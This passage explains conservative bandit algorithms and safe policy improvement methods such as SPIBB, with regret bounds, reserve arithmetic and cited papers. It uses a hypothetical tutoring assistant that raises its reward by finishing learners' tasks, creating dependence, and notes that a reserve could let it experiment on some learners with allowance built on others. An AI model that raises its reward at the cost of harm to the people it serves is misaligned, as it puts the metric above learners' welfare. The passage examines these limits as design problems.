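If the default earns 0.6 per round and α is 0.1, each default round adds 0.06 to the reserve. An experiment that might earn nothing can use up 0.54, so it takes nine default rounds to build enough reserve for one experiment.

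With high probability, the constraint holds in every round. Over n rounds with K alternatives, regret grows at most in proportion to √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the default's average reward and L is a logarithmic factor. The second term is the regret added by caution. Using the default until the reserve is large enough for unrestricted experiments would multiply the whole regret by about 1/(αμ₀). *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) later reduced the regret added by caution to an amount that doesn't grow with n.

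Safe policy improvement starts from records of a baseline policy. The algorithm SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), searches for a better policy but copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever the records contain too few examples. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the new policy's reward is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most a small amount ζ below the baseline's. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also uses the baseline when the evidence is weak. In more than 2,000 synthetic trials, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

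*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees can require substantial data for every state and action. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) says that existing guarantees mostly cover fixed datasets and small problems that fit in a table. It develops versions for agents that keep learning with neural networks.

These guarantees don't limit harm by themselves. An assistant that switches from coaching to finishing every task raises its reward from 18 to 30, which is a safe improvement in this sense but creates 30 units of dependence. The designer has to constrain the cost separately. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends the guarantees to several objectives, each with its own constraint, and low harm could be one of those objectives.

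The mathematics still applies if the designer can measure harm as promptly as revenue, but dependence may not show until an exam months later. Until then, the conservative algorithm cannot reliably calculate how much allowance is left. Experiments are also slower when the baseline does little harm. If the old assistant creates a third of a unit of harm per session and α is 0.1, each ordinary session adds 0.033 units of allowance. The assistant would then need 19 ordinary sessions before trying one that might create 1 unit. With a harmless baseline, it could never try such a session.

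The reserve also has the same problem as an average budget. The assistant could build it up with some learners and use it to experiment on others, so each learner needs a separate reserve.

SPIBB has a similar weakness because it falls back on the baseline when data are scarce. This limits the risk to revenue, since the company already knows it can accept what the baseline earns. But learners with unusual difficulties appear rarely in the records, so SPIBB would keep treating them as the old assistant did, even if the old assistant harmed them most.
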